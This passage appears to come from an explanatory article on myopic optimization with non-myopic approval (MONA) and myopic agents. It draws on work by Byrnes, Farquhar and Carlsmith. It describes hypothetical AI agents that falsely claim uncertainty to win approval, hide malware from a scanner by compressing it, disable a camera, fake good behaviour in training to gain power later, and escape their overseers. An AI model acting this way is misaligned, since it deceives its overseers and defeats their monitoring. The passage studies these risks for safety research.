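The auditor also needs context. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This might be exactly what the project needs, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about the design so far. Training favours whatever gets the highest score, so the auditor has to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that sound equally reasonable. Byrnes suspects this could take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

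Gathering information raises a similar difficulty. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI is unsure. The auditor can judge their own uncertainty, but the AI may know more or less than they do, and it has no reason to be honest if a false claim of uncertainty would score better. The planner that Kaelbling and colleagues describe avoids this problem because it calculates the value of information from its own belief state, whereas an overseer has to guess what the agent believes.

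Two adjustments would help, but each weakens the protection. Asking the agent to explain itself could supply the missing context, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this also makes single-step hacking more likely, since the agent can learn to write persuasive explanations. The designer could also lengthen the horizon to cover the purchase of the standard and the calculation that uses it. A reward for a correct calculation would then also credit the purchase, and the overseer wouldn't need to know what the agent was unsure about. But in the room, a four-step horizon was enough to make shutting the camera worthwhile.

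Byrnes's estimate of the disadvantage assumes that advanced AI will learn much as a human brain does, by reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world. Byrnes warns that the estimate may not apply to language models, and worries that the objections have good answers. A language model starts with much knowledge from human text, so approval doesn't have to teach it everything the job requires. The problem in the bolt example would still arise for any agent that knows its project better than the auditor does.

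When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in 2025, they advised developers not to use it on the systems of that time and to improve their monitoring first. They recommended considering MONA where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some of them.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that is trained to make money and discovers that it can email people malicious software. A simple scanner catches the software. If the designer then penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the file unless the overseer thinks doing so is useful for the job. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind resistant bacteria.

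### Myopic training and myopic agents

An agent trained myopically may still choose actions for their later consequences. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

Under non-myopic approval, an overseer might rate actions by their likely effects over the next year. An agent that can predict those effects will be better at predicting the ratings, so training rewards the ability to make long-term plans, even though it never rewards the agent for carrying one out. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that short episodes designed to produce long-term optimization also make a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. Such goals could lead it to behave well in training so that it can gain power later.

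Byrnes describes how this might happen. An agent that expects a project to succeed will usually get a good rating for its next step, because the auditor expects the same thing. The agent could come to want the project to succeed, and training would reinforce that desire as long as acting on it improved the next rating. If the agent gave up immediate approval for a later result, training would discourage that choice. But the first such choice might be to escape its overseers' control, and then the correction would come too late.

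Conversely, an agent with truly myopic aims may act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that cares only about the present step but doesn't know which step it is in. The agent can press a button that causes harm on steps after the thousandth. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step, it leaves the button alone. A gain of 1 from pressing the button and a loss of 10 on the later steps would give this threshold. An observer who saw only the agent's choice could easily conclude that it was protecting its future.
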